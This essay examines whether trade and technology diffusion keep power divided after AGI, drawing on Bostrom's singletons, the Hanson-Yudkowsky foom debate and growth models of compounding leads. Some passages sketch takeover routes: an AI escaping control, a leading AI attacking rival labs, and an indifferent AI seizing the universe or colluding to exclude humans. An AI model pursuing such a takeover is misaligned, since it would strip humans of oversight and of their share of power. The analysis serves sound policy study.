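# Whether trade and the spread of technology keep power divided after advanced AI

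## What a multipolar world is and what could end it

In a multipolar world, several independent actors hold enough power that none can dictate to the rest. Today's world fits this description, since no government can set the laws or borders of all the others. Writers on artificial intelligence use the term more broadly, for any future in which no single state, company or AI system takes over. They ask whether such a division of power would survive artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people.

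Two economic arguments lead to opposite conclusions about whether power would stay divided after advanced AI. The first is that nobody can pull far ahead, because everyone depends on a specialized world economy and rivals soon copy whatever the leader invents. The economist Robin Hanson defended a version of this view against the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The second is that AI changes the way economies grow, so a modest lead compounds until the leader produces nearly everything.

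### Singletons

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) named the opposite of a multipolar world a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart would qualify. A moral code would also qualify if everyone adopted and enforced it and it coordinated behaviour tightly enough. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach.

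Because the definition concerns only the top level, a singleton can contain much variety. Bostrom compares it to a liberal democratic state, whose citizens pursue their own goals, and suggests that a machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions and otherwise go unnoticed. So a market with millions of traders doesn't prove that power is divided.

A multipolar world could give way to a singleton by conquest, by one actor outgrowing the others, or by agreement. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how a state with a decisive lead in AI could take the first route, turning anarchy, the absence of any authority above states, into hierarchy, and how an AI that escaped control might itself end up at the top of it. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research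 organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines the second route, in which a country's share of world output grows until it dominates, without any aggression or breach of international norms. Bostrom expects support for an agreed singleton to build if problems that only a singleton can solve become more pressing, perhaps after a catastrophe, much as the League of Nations and the United Nations followed world wars.

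Bostrom thought it more likely than not that Earth-originating life would eventually form a singleton, partly because human organisation has grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and international bodies. This trend is weak evidence that a singleton will follow, because international bodies coexist with sovereign states. Bostrom also named cryptography as a technology that could work against central control.

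A good singleton could stop arms races and prevent a wasteful scramble to colonize space. A bad one could do more lasting damage than a bad government does today. When a single country has a ruinous economic system, its neighbours overtake it, people leave, and better ideas eventually filter in from abroad. A singleton would have no neighbours to limit the damage in these ways, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever.

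The outcome also matters because groups with different values can bargain over the future only if more than one of them holds power. In an example from Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a majority with common-sense values shapes the Milky Way as it likes while a utilitarian minority takes the other reachable galaxies, and each side gets nearly everything it wants. Concentrated power makes such a deal less likely, though threats between rival groups could also spoil it.

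### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014) added the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines it as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely, and treats whether this is technically possible as deeply uncertain. Such an advantage is one way to create a singleton, but an actor could have it and choose not to use it, and a singleton could be formed by treaty without it.

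A decisive strategic advantage is always relative to particular rivals. As the reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out, a technology that would have let its owner conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little now. Domination may also require much more than the power to destroy. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that a very advanced AI system might give its owner a decisive advantage over rivals who have only today's models, but not over rivals whose AI is slightly behind.

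*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) proposes that a self-improving AI could end a multipolar world only if the time it takes to double its capability is much shorter than its lead over the nearest competitor. If training a successor takes three to six months, which the essay describes as common at the start of 2026, a six-month lead allows one or two rounds of improvement. The leader must then turn its superior intelligence into power before the others catch up. Winning elections or cornering markets would probably take too long, so the essay identifies a cyberattack on rival laboratories as the fastest method. Faster training would weaken this argument, as would AI that learns without retraining, which the essay acknowledges is possible.

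Analysts also disagree about how AI would affect nuclear deterrence. Some cited by Rendall and colleagues worry that AI could neutralise an enemy's nuclear deterrent by finding its hidden submarines or building a leak-proof missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such efforts, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures.

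### Gains from trade

The case for lasting interdependence begins with Ricardo's *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), which describes England and Portugal each producing cloth and wine, in an imagined example, and gives the number of workers each country would need for a year. On the usual reading, the figures refer to one fixed quantity of each good.

| | Cloth | Wine |
|---|---|---|
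| England | 100 | 120 |
| Portugal | 90 | 80 |

Portugal needs less labor than England to make either good. Without trade, England needs 220 worker-years to produce one unit of each good, and Portugal needs 170. If England instead makes two units of cloth, Portugal makes two units of wine, and they swap one for one, each still ends up with one unit of each good, but England uses only 200 worker-years and Portugal 160. These savings of 20 and 10 worker-years are the gains from trade, the extra that parties get by specializing and exchanging instead of each producing everything.

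The swap works because the two countries differ in how much wine they give up to make cloth. With the labour that makes a unit of cloth, Portugal could make 1.125 units of wine, while England could make only about 0.83. Both gain from trading if the price of a unit of cloth, measured in units of wine, is between those two figures. Economists call this comparative advantage.

If Portugal needed 50 workers for cloth and 60 for wine, half as many as England needs for each, wine would take 1.2 times as much labor as cloth in both countries, and neither would gain from trade. Large differences in productivity do not by themselves create a reason to trade.

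Ricardo's example also assumes that neither party can easily replace the other. He recognized that English capitalists, and consumers in both countries, would be better off if England's capital and labour moved to Portugal and made the cloth there. With the numbers above, two units of each good would then take 340 worker-years instead of 360. Ricardo thought this move does not happen because owners fear for capital they cannot oversee and people dislike leaving home for a strange government and new laws. England keeps its place in the trade because of these barriers. The owner of advanced AI might be able to copy its own workers at will, and would then face much weaker barriers.

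The example also has no armies, so Portugal can buy cloth or weave it but can't take it by force. And it compares how each country does with and without trade, not how the two countries do relative to each other, so both can gain while one pulls ahead.

### Diffusion and two kinds of growth

Technological diffusion is the spread of inventions from their makers to others, through purchase, imitation, staff movement, publication or theft. It helps followers catch up because copying is usually easier than discovery. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long stretches of the twentieth century by adopting existing technology. Forethought uses this example to explain why followers might keep up after AGI. Customers could train their own models on the outputs of an AI they pay to use, or take apart a robot to learn how it works.

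Trade spreads technology. In a scenario from Forethought's essay, American AI systems instruct German workers in building new machines in existing German factories. The American company earns money, but the machines, and the next generation they help build, are in Germany. A leader that wanted to prevent this would have to give up the sale.

Whether a follower needs to copy at all depends on how economies grow. Under exponential growth, output rises by the same percentage every year. If two countries grow at the same rate, their relative sizes don't change, so an economy eight times as large as the other stays that way.

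When growth is superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself rises over time, the relative sizes of economies may change. Suppose that an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, and that one country is twice as large as another and grows at 4% a year against the other's 2%. By the time the larger economy has grown fivefold, the smaller has grown by only two thirds. The larger is then six times the size of the smaller, although both follow the same rule. This calculation leaves out trade and the spread of technology, which might undo the divergence.

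Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, while growth in total world output sped up greatly over the past 10,000 years. Growth could accelerate again if AGI and robots let societies turn output directly into more labour, which would produce more output, and so on. According to Forethought, most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

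### Three claims and three kinds of actor

Defenders of a multipolar future tend to treat three claims as one: that no actor can outgrow the rest, that a leader's technology spreads to its rivals, and that an economy of many AI agents is stable. Each claim needs its own evidence. The spread of technology might keep rivals roughly equal without preventing a war between them, and a leader might conquer the world without outgrowing it. Whether each claim holds also depends on whether the actor is a company, a country or a bloc of allies.

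Outgrowing the rest of the world looks hardest for a company. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post about Bostrom's book, Paul Christiano noted that even if a team with a billion-dollar budget became 10,000 times more productive, it would produce only a modest fraction of world output. Forethought thinks a company could succeed only by first monopolizing the most advanced AI and then acquiring more than half of the world's physical capital, which it considers unlikely but "strikingly plausible". For a country, the threshold is half of world output. The United States produces about a quarter, so the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it, unless its lead in AI first raised its share above half. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

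A company can keep its technology from leaking more easily than a country or a bloc can, because it has a single management that can refuse any sale that would help a competitor. A country has many firms that compete to sell abroad, and its government would have to block deals that would make the country richer. A bloc has to let technology circulate among its members while keeping it from outsiders, as the United States and its allies have begun to do with export controls on AI chips.

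All of this could change if AI systems replaced human researchers. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks and spying would then fall sharply, because no human would know the secrets. The commenter adds that even a small nation with a large enough head start could outgrow everyone else if the others neither attacked it nor imposed a very strong embargo. The argument depends on AI systems keeping secrets better than people do, and it does not cover the products a leader sells.

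The claim about stability rests largely on coalitions. According to *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, a leading AI that could defeat any single rival might lose to several at once, an idea drawn from strategy games in which players gang up on whoever is ahead. By the essay's own account, the effect has been weaker among historical states than in games, where communication is effortless and players care only about winning.

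If one company owns all the agents, their economy may be stable, but it is not multipolar. Within a country, a government can hold agents to the law and stop a faction from breaking away, but a bloc may have no such authority above it. Forethought gives the example of 100 people who each control an equal share of output. Fifty-one of them could trade only with one another and outgrow the other 49, and then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. The 51 might foresee this and never break away, although a shared ideology or a binding commitment could remove their fear of being excluded next.

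Even if power stays divided among AI systems, humans may not have a share of it. *Superintelligence 17*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter on multipolar outcomes, considers the arrival of cheap substitutes for human workers, if it happens quickly and under light regulation and strong property rights. Wages then fall to about the price of the substitute, possibly below what a person needs to live on, and all income goes to the owners of capital. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom the same summary quotes, disagrees, arguing that machines will always complement somebody's work and that the law of comparative advantage will still hold. But gains from trade may still be too small to provide a living wage. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* raises the worry that competition might also favour AI systems that devote no resources to human welfare. According to *The polarity problem*, superintelligences that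 act on their own to gain and keep power are likely to shape the future more or less exclusively, though it leaves open whether there would be one or several. If people can no longer earn a living from their work, their welfare would depend largely on whether they own capital and whether any of the powerful AI systems act on their behalf.

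## The argument that one AI project cannot outgrow the world economy

Robin Hanson expects machines to do nearly all mental work eventually, and he thinks the world economy might then grow much faster than it does today. But he finds it implausible that one small AI project could grow this way by itself, rising quickly from a tiny share of the world's capability to more than everyone else's combined. This is called a local explosion, or "foom". In the version he argues against, the project's system starts out so weak that one person with ordinary tools can usually beat it, and within weeks it can take over the world.

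The argument rests on the economic claims that producers depend on specialists elsewhere and that most progress consists of small improvements, far too many for any one group to make alone.

### The division of labour

*Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson, 1999) traces modern wealth to a worldwide division of labour. Until a few centuries ago, most people lived in small groups that made nearly everything they used. Then towns filled with specialists, and later whole towns and regions specialized and traded with one another. The gains from specialization exceed the cost of transporting so many goods, partly because specialists who work near each other are better at improving what they do.

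Hanson thinks futurists expect far too much autarky, which is economic self-sufficiency without outside trade. He suggests they unconsciously picture the small tribe in which human minds evolved. One of his examples is a refrigerator-sized factory that could build any product, including a copy of itself, from a few simple feedstocks. When he wrote, manufacturing accounted for about 15% of output, and the physical capital behind it for about 5%. Control over individual atoms would make that capital cheap. But a self-sufficient factory would also have to automate quality control, waste management and recovery from errors, which would require very advanced AI.

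Hanson argues that a small group could take over the world only with a very unusual technology. A few researchers would have to be able to keep advancing it at will, without relying on anything outside their field, and success in that field alone would have to be enough to overpower everyone else. He knew of no such technology. Designing smaller chips, for instance, keeps getting harder, and the industry still makes progress because a richer world can spend more on the problem. In earlier times, when regions were isolated from one another, the smaller ones grew more slowly.

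The remarks about tribal minds are a weak argument, since a biased forecaster can still be right. The point about chips is stronger, but it mostly concerns incentives. Hanson grants that self-sufficiency is physically possible but doubts people would choose it, because isolated groups give up so much. An actor that expected to rule the world might accept that loss, or avoid most of it by buying chips and reading published research while keeping its own discoveries secret.

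### Many small innovations

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints an exchange of blog posts from late 2008 and the transcript of their 2011 in-person debate. Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which improves a set of tools, uses the better tools to improve them again, and keeps the results to itself until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries.

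The closest real case Hanson knew of was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people could use computers to build ever better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools never seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson doubts that a few missing ideas held Engelbart back. He argues that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

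Hanson later made the same objection to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He defines intelligence as average ability across many mental tasks. Brains and software both perform these tasks by combining specialized modules. A system that could out-invent people across many fields would therefore need better versions of thousands of modules, and he thinks this would take far more invention than a project on the scale of the early nuclear weapons programmes could manage. He compares the expectation that one project could do it to a blacksmith in the year 1000 hearing that "industry" is coming and imagining that he could forge it alone.

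Secrecy makes it even harder for one project to outgrow the world economy. A team that improves software usually sells access to it and uses the income to pay for the next project. A team that hides its work forgoes that income, while outsiders keep building on each other's improvements. Better software may help its owners write better software, but this gives the project no lead if outsiders' software helps them almost as much. So Hanson asks what would let one project innovate faster than the rest of the world combined.

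Anyone who forecasts a local explosion has to answer that question. Secrecy costs less than Hanson suggests, though, because a company can sell access to an AI system without handing over the system itself. Customers may learn something from its outputs, but the company earns revenue and keeps most of its secrets.

Hanson allows one exception: brain emulation, in which a scan of a human brain runs as software. An emulation that is almost right is useless, but one that works can do whatever the original person could. If computing were already cheap when one team solved the last problem, that team could run a huge workforce before anyone else had a single emulated worker. Hanson thought this order of events fairly unlikely.

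### The length of a takeoff

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the length of a takeoff with the leading project's head start over the next one. A takeoff is the period in which a machine goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Progress speeds up after the "crossover", when the system's own work starts to drive most of its further improvement. If the takeoff is shorter than the head start, the first project completes its takeoff before the next one begins.

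Bostrom considers a takeoff that lasts anywhere from minutes to a few years more likely than one that lasts decades. He bases his estimate of the gap between projects on nuclear weapons and rockets, which countries acquired years or decades apart. If takeoff lasted six months and the leading project were two years ahead, it would have the world's only superintelligence for eighteen months before its nearest rival began its own takeoff. He concludes that a singleton is likely unless the projects collaborate extensively beforehand. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* later makes the same comparison in its condition that a leader's capability must double much faster than its rivals can catch up.

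The comparison does not answer Hanson's question, because it assumes a short takeoff. A project could be years ahead of every direct competitor and still improve slowly if most of what it needs comes from the wider economy.

Yudkowsky thought an AI might go from below human ability to far above it within a week, but he also wrote that a rise lasting two years would support the same conclusion. Hanson pointed out that if outsiders noticed such an AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but not unheard of.

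### How much of its own progress a project makes

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could never have taken over the world, and his explanation is close to Hanson's. If a group creates only 1% of the progress it uses and gets the rest from outside, a tool that makes the group's researchers 50% more productive raises its overall rate of progress by only 0.5%. Yudkowsky noted that a gain this small is hard to distinguish from noise. The same tool would raise the rate by 45% for a group that created 90% of the progress it used.

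Yudkowsky therefore worries about projects that absorb their supply chains. He guessed that a modern computer sent back to 1950 would not have let even the Soviet Union take over the world, because the computing industry relies on a chain of chip factories. A machine that could build almost anything, including more of itself, might have made a takeover possible if it came with a library of designs.

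Self-sufficiency comes in degrees. A factory might make 25%, 50% or 90% of its own parts and still need to buy one expensive chip. By the time one country's factories could make all their own parts, other countries would have factories nearly as good, and would still have their nuclear missiles. For this reason, Yudkowsky was willing to believe that advanced manufacturing could arrive without giving any state a sudden advantage.

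Yudkowsky expected AI to be more dangerous because it could absorb research as well as production. He imagined emulated researchers who run 10,000 times faster than people, in a world where factories can put any new design into use at once. For these researchers, 50 minutes is about a year. If one state found a way to make its researchers think 50% faster, and found it 50 minutes before its rivals, they would gain an extra half-year of work to look for the next improvement. He did not expect this scenario to happen, but used it to show that races become less stable as competitors need less from outside.

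Hanson and Yudkowsky agree that a project's prospects depend on how much of its own progress and supplies it can provide, but Hanson expects that share to stay small, while Yudkowsky expects AI to make it large. An owner of advanced AI could run millions of copies trained for different jobs, dividing labour among them without trading with anyone. The owner would still need chips, energy and raw materials. A company has to buy nearly all of these, a large country can supply many of them, and a bloc of allies might supply almost all, so Hanson's argument gets weaker as the actor gets larger.

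A government might also take over a company's project. Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts to the debate, very much doubted that an American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave such a project in private hands.

### Three technology landscapes

In "Total Tech Wars", Hanson warned that people could create a fight to the finish by expecting one. By his definition, a total war exists as soon as any substantial group believes it does, since that group stops cooperating and others may have to respond in kind. Any big technology can look like the decisive battle in such a war, but most conflicts in modern societies are peaceful and respect property rights, and the winners rarely do much harm with their gains. Governments have also wasted a lot of money on technology races because they overestimated the benefits of coming first. Hanson asked why AI should be different.

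Yudkowsky answered in the comments with three possible landscapes.

| Landscape | If participants share technology | If they do not share |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Nobody dominates | Nobody dominates |
| Steep | Nobody dominates | One participant pulls ahead through compound growth and dominates |
| With cliffs, or with progress that is hard to share | One participant can still get the option of taking over | One participant can still get the option of taking over |

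On a steep landscape, sharing keeps power divided because the leader then controls only a small fraction of total progress. Where there are cliffs, participants may trade all their discoveries until one of them makes a further discovery that is enough for a takeover. A participant might also leave the arrangement and hide its own work while still following what the others publish. Expecting a war can cause one only on the steep landscape, because only there does the outcome depend on whether people share. Yudkowsky placed nanotechnology on the steep landscape and AI among the cliffs.

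Hanson replied that he had not yet seen the argument for putting AI there, and the classification does not include one. A list he made earlier in the debate is more useful for deciding the matter. He said that a winner's margin grows when early wins help with later ones and when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It shrinks when firms need each other's inputs, when information leaks, and when common standards make leaked information easier to use. Yudkowsky accepted every item and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work.

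Yudkowsky also considered an AI that is indifferent to human welfare and already has a decisive lead. It gets 10 units of value if it shares its technology and trades, and 1,000 if it takes over the universe, so it takes over. The numbers are illustrative, and the example treats success as certain. If a failed attempt left the AI with nothing, trying would still be better than trading whenever its chance of success was above 1%. If it lost 1,000 units by failing, it would need a chance slightly better than even. The comparison therefore shows little about an AI whose rivals could punish a failed attempt.

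Hanson thought that if there were many AIs, they would have their own reasons to keep the peace. They would rely on property rights for protection from one another, and exterminating humans would threaten the institutions that enforce those rights. Yudkowsky thought AIs could easily agree to exclude humans, who would be slow and defenceless, from the property system. History offers some support for both views. Property systems have often protected weak owners, but they have also at times excluded whole peoples while continuing to work for everyone else.

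In "Singletons Rule OK", Yudkowsky defined a winner-take-all technology as one that gives some local actor the option of becoming a singleton, even if the actor never takes that option. Like Bostrom, he thought that worldwide rules could prevent arms races and a wasteful scramble for space. He added that without such rules, nobody could stop a sadist from tormenting captive minds in a distant star system. If no AI could take over, he would try for a constitution that a majority could control.

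Hanson agreed that people might want a singleton if they could choose the kind. He objected to announcing the plan, because most people who thought an AI project could take over the world would treat its plan to do so as an act of war. If AIs could not take over easily, the announcement would cause a needless and dangerous conflict. This concern applies to every landscape, including the one Yudkowsky thought was real.

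### Architecture and content

In "Wrapping Up", at the end of the 2008 exchange, Hanson traced most of the disagreement to whether AI improves mainly through content, his term for a system's small, modular features, or through architecture, his term for its most important and least modular features. If AI improves mainly by accumulating content, and developers follow common standards, the whole industry might grow very quickly without any one project getting far ahead. A small team could get far ahead only if a few architectural ideas made an enormous difference.

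Hanson reasoned that a system able to take over the world would need about ten billion times the capacity of one person, which would take 34 doublings from a human level. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's power would multiply it about a million times, which he considered nowhere near enough. In his nine years as an AI researcher, he had seen the same few architectural ideas come back under new names.

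Yudkowsky did not think minds add up in this way. A chimpanzee's brain is about a quarter the size of a human's, yet four chimpanzees cannot do one person's work. Similarly, ten thousand researchers cannot do in a year what a hundred could do in a century. An AI also would not have to match humanity at everything if one powerful technology was enough. He guessed that after reaching the critical point, an AI would have to improve by a factor of between a hundred and a million to develop advanced nanotechnology. If he and Hanson were measuring the same thing, which is doubtful, twenty doublings would just cover that range.

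His main evidence was human evolution. Chimpanzee and human brains have almost the same areas, yet relatively small changes over about five million years led to science and industry. In 2011 he estimated that AI needed about ten more insights as large as the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. Hanson attributed the human breakthrough to language and culture, which let people accumulate knowledge from others, and asked how many more changes of that size were left to find. He compared a mind to New York, which is valuable because of the countless things people do there. In his view, a city with a better street plan in an empty desert would attract few of those activities.

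Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about the work of the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. In the 1980s Lenat built Eurisko, a program that could modify itself but soon stopped improving. He concluded that it knew too little and started Cyc, a database of common-sense facts that people enter by hand. Hanson found Lenat's reasoning plausible and expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge. Yudkowsky dismissed nearly all of that knowledge as fake, labels that meant something only to the people who read them.

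The two views led to opposite forecasts about whether AI projects would share improvements. Yudkowsky expected AI systems to have trouble exchanging what they learned. Two AIs that each see an apple for the first time will form their own internal concepts of it, and if their designs differ, neither can read the other's. A project's improvements would therefore stay with that project. In "Shared AI Wins", Hanson replied that new technologies usually begin in a confusing variety of forms before one becomes standard, as happened with cars after a period when some ran on steam. He expected loners who started from scratch to lose to groups that shared their improvements.

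### How developers have built AI since

Hanson's forecast about sharing turned out to be more accurate than Yudkowsky's, which in 2011 compared AI projects to species that share genes only among their own members. Nearly all leading language models use some version of the transformer, a neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Many developers also release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and engineers adapt these to new purposes without repeating the original training.

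Yudkowsky was partly right about the obstacle, since engineers usually cannot cut a skill out of one network and insert it into an unrelated one. They get around this with distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Yudkowsky had noted that cheap computing makes it easier to share data and let each system do its own learning, and distillation works in roughly that way. But it also lets improvements spread between projects, which he did not expect. The sharing is far from complete, because the leading companies keep the parameters of their best models and many of their training methods secret.

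Yudkowsky's view of AI architecture has held up better than Hanson's. A single model can now translate, write software and answer medical questions, and it learns most of this through a general training procedure. Developers did not have to assemble it from thousands of separately designed modules, and Cyc's hand-entered facts played no significant part. Hanson suggested in 1999 that software might become collectively much smarter than people long before any single module could pass a Turing test, which requires a machine to pass for a human in conversation. Individual language models have since passed versions of that test. In 2008 he called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical architecture, but large neural networks have come much closer to this than he thought possible.

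Yet Hanson also insisted that AI would have to inherit large parts of what humans already know, and language models do this by training on an enormous amount of human writing. Yudkowsky had expected a well-designed mind to do more than a person with less data. He had also rejected neural networks for his own work because he thought builders should understand how their AI thinks. Today's leading models are neural networks, and their developers only partly understand them.

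Tillman (2026) thinks test-time scaling has probably sped up the progress of general AI capabilities. This method lets a model use more computing power while it works on an answer, mainly by writing out long chains of reasoning. A single method that helps with so many kinds of task fits Yudkowsky's view of architecture better than Hanson's. But it did not give OpenAI, its pioneer, a lasting monopoly. OpenAI released its first model of this kind in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released one with open weights about four months later.

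Yudkowsky also listed some paths that AI should not take if he was right. In one, programmers smoothly improve a system until it is somewhat smarter than a very smart human, and it never starts to improve itself explosively. He allowed that programmers might reach average human ability this way, but he thought a sudden rise was more likely and said that gradual progress to that level would count against him to some degree. Most progress since 2008 has been gradual, with each new release relying on human researchers, more data and more computing power. AI systems have only recently begun to do a substantial part of the research themselves, so his forecast of explosive self-improvement has had little testing so far.

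Yudkowsky was most wrong about how much capital AI would need. In the 2011 debate, he and Hanson discussed a team with a "brain in a box in a basement", and Yudkowsky thought that success would depend more on good methods and well-chosen people than on large amounts of computing power. Leading developers now spend billions of dollars on data centres. Many of their chips are designed by the American company Nvidia and made in Taiwan by TSMC, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. This is the kind of interdependence that Hanson described, and it gives several countries the power to slow a leading project.

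The same spending weakens another part of Hanson's case, because he was arguing against a project that starts with a tiny fraction of the world's resources. To match everyone else combined, a project that starts with a millionth of the world's capability has to outgrow the rest by a factor of about a million. A project that starts with 1% has to outgrow them by a factor of 99, and a country that starts with 25% by a factor of only three.

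## Growth models in which the leader pulls away

If a country with a quarter of world output grew by 3% a year and everyone else by 2%, it would need more than a century to match the rest of the world combined. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's essay on whether one country could outgrow the world, thinks advanced AI could let a country do this much faster. His argument requires that growth accelerate once machines can do all the work, and that a country's growth depend mainly on its own size.

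### Why automation could speed up growth

Economists usually explain output by labour, capital (machines and buildings) and technology. A rich country today can build more machines but can't produce more workers in the same way, so after a point each extra machine adds less output. Davidson attributes the long acceleration of world output to population growth. Extra output led to more people, so labour grew along with capital and technology. This stopped happening when people in richer countries began to have fewer children.

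AGI and capable robots would restore the link, because a country could then spend its output on more workers. Suppose a fully automated economy produces 0.4 units of output a year for each unit of machinery. If it invests 20% of its output in new machines and 5% of its machines wear out each year, it grows by 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3% a year. If research then doubles what each machine produces, growth rises to 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.05, or 11%. Higher output also pays for more research, so the growth rate can keep rising.

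Without the research, this economy's machines and output would keep growing at a constant 3% a year. In their survey of the economics of full automation, Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would raise the growth rate dramatically, and that automating research would speed up this rise but might not cause it alone. Accelerating growth matters more to the balance of power than fast growth, because economies that grow at the same constant rate keep the same relative sizes, however high that rate is.

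A similar loop could run in software. Suppose AI systems do all AI research, and each doubling in software quality lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If each doubling takes 1.4 times as much work as the last, twice as many researchers finish it in 70% of the time. If the first doubling takes a year, infinitely many doublings would fit into about three years and four months. If each doubling instead takes four times as much work as the last, it takes twice as long, and progress slows down. The dividing line is exactly twice as much work, where every doubling takes the same time.

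Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the usual way of judging whether AI progress will become explosive. If software quality has grown faster than the research inputs behind it, an explosion looks likely. The article then explains why limits on doing research in parallel could delay one. Yudkowsky noted the same limit for human researchers. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the software loop must also eventually run up against the available hardware, while growth from machines that build more machines could keep accelerating until natural resources become scarce.

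Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine these loops. In their model, progress in one field helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth explodes if these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, they fully automate software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation reaches new tasks quickly enough.

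### Why many economists expect slower growth

Other economists doubt that automation will reach the last tasks so quickly. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat production as a set of tasks that are all essential. Output then depends on the scarcest tasks, which they call weak links. They calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks account for a share s of all costs, output rises by a factor of

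(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

Here σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At zero, no amount of one task can make up for less of another, and at one, an unlimited supply of a single task would be enough for unlimited output. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. At that value, infinitely productive software would raise US output by less than 2%, since software accounts for about 2% of it. If mental work worth a third of output became infinitely productive, total output would rise by less than a fifth. But these results are sensitive to σ. The same change in mental work would raise output by 50% if σ were 0.5, and would more than triple it if σ were 0.75.

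Even if weak links prevent explosive growth, the leader can still become much larger than other countries. By the same formula, infinite automation of 95% of tasks would multiply output by about 3.6. If only one country achieved this, and it started with 25% of world output, its output would rise from 25 to about 90 while the rest of the world stayed at 75. The leader would then produce about 55% of world output. Its growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, so other countries could regain their share by automating the same 95%.

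Jones and Tonetti also simulate the coming decades, with machines taking over research tasks as well as production. If AI continues the historical pattern of American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) discusses a version in which growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fastest scenario. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones allows.

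*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices at great speed while a person still decides which matrix to invert. Jones concludes that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) uses his arguments to support the forecast in its title, while accepting that AI itself will keep improving very quickly.

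Most economists expect even less growth than these models allow. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI specialists, skilled forecasters and the public. The median respondent in each group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year. Experts expected growth of only about 4% even in a scenario where AI progresses rapidly and surpasses people at many mental and physical tasks. Their forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive.

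A summary of the Forecasting Research Institute's study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, gives the economists' reasons. Electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, power plants and data centres take years to build, and no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. The last point is weak evidence about full automation, since no economy has had machines that could do all its work. The economists were also quite unsure, with an 80% range of 1% to 7% for growth in 2050 after rapid AI progress. If the United States grew at 7% for 25 years while everyone else grew at 3%, its share of world output would rise from 25% to about 46% without any acceleration in growth.

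### How a lead compounds

In the simplest version of the model in Forethought's essay, countries neither trade nor copy one another, and each country's growth rate is proportional to its output, Y. The amount it adds each year is the growth rate times output, so

dY/dt = kY²,

where k is a constant. Dividing both sides by Y² shows that 1/Y falls at the steady rate k. If output starts at Y0, then 1/Y(t) = 1/Y0 − kt, which rearranges to

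Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t).

Suppose k is 0.001, time is measured in years, and the world consists of a leader that produces 60 units and a follower that produces 40. At the start, the leader grows by 6% a year and the follower by 4%.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |
| 16.6 | 15,000 | 119 | 99% |

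Most of the divergence happens in the last few months. The follower grows along the same path as the leader, always about eight years and four months behind. At first this delay makes the leader's economy only 50% larger than the follower's, but once output doubles every few weeks, the same delay makes it enormously larger.

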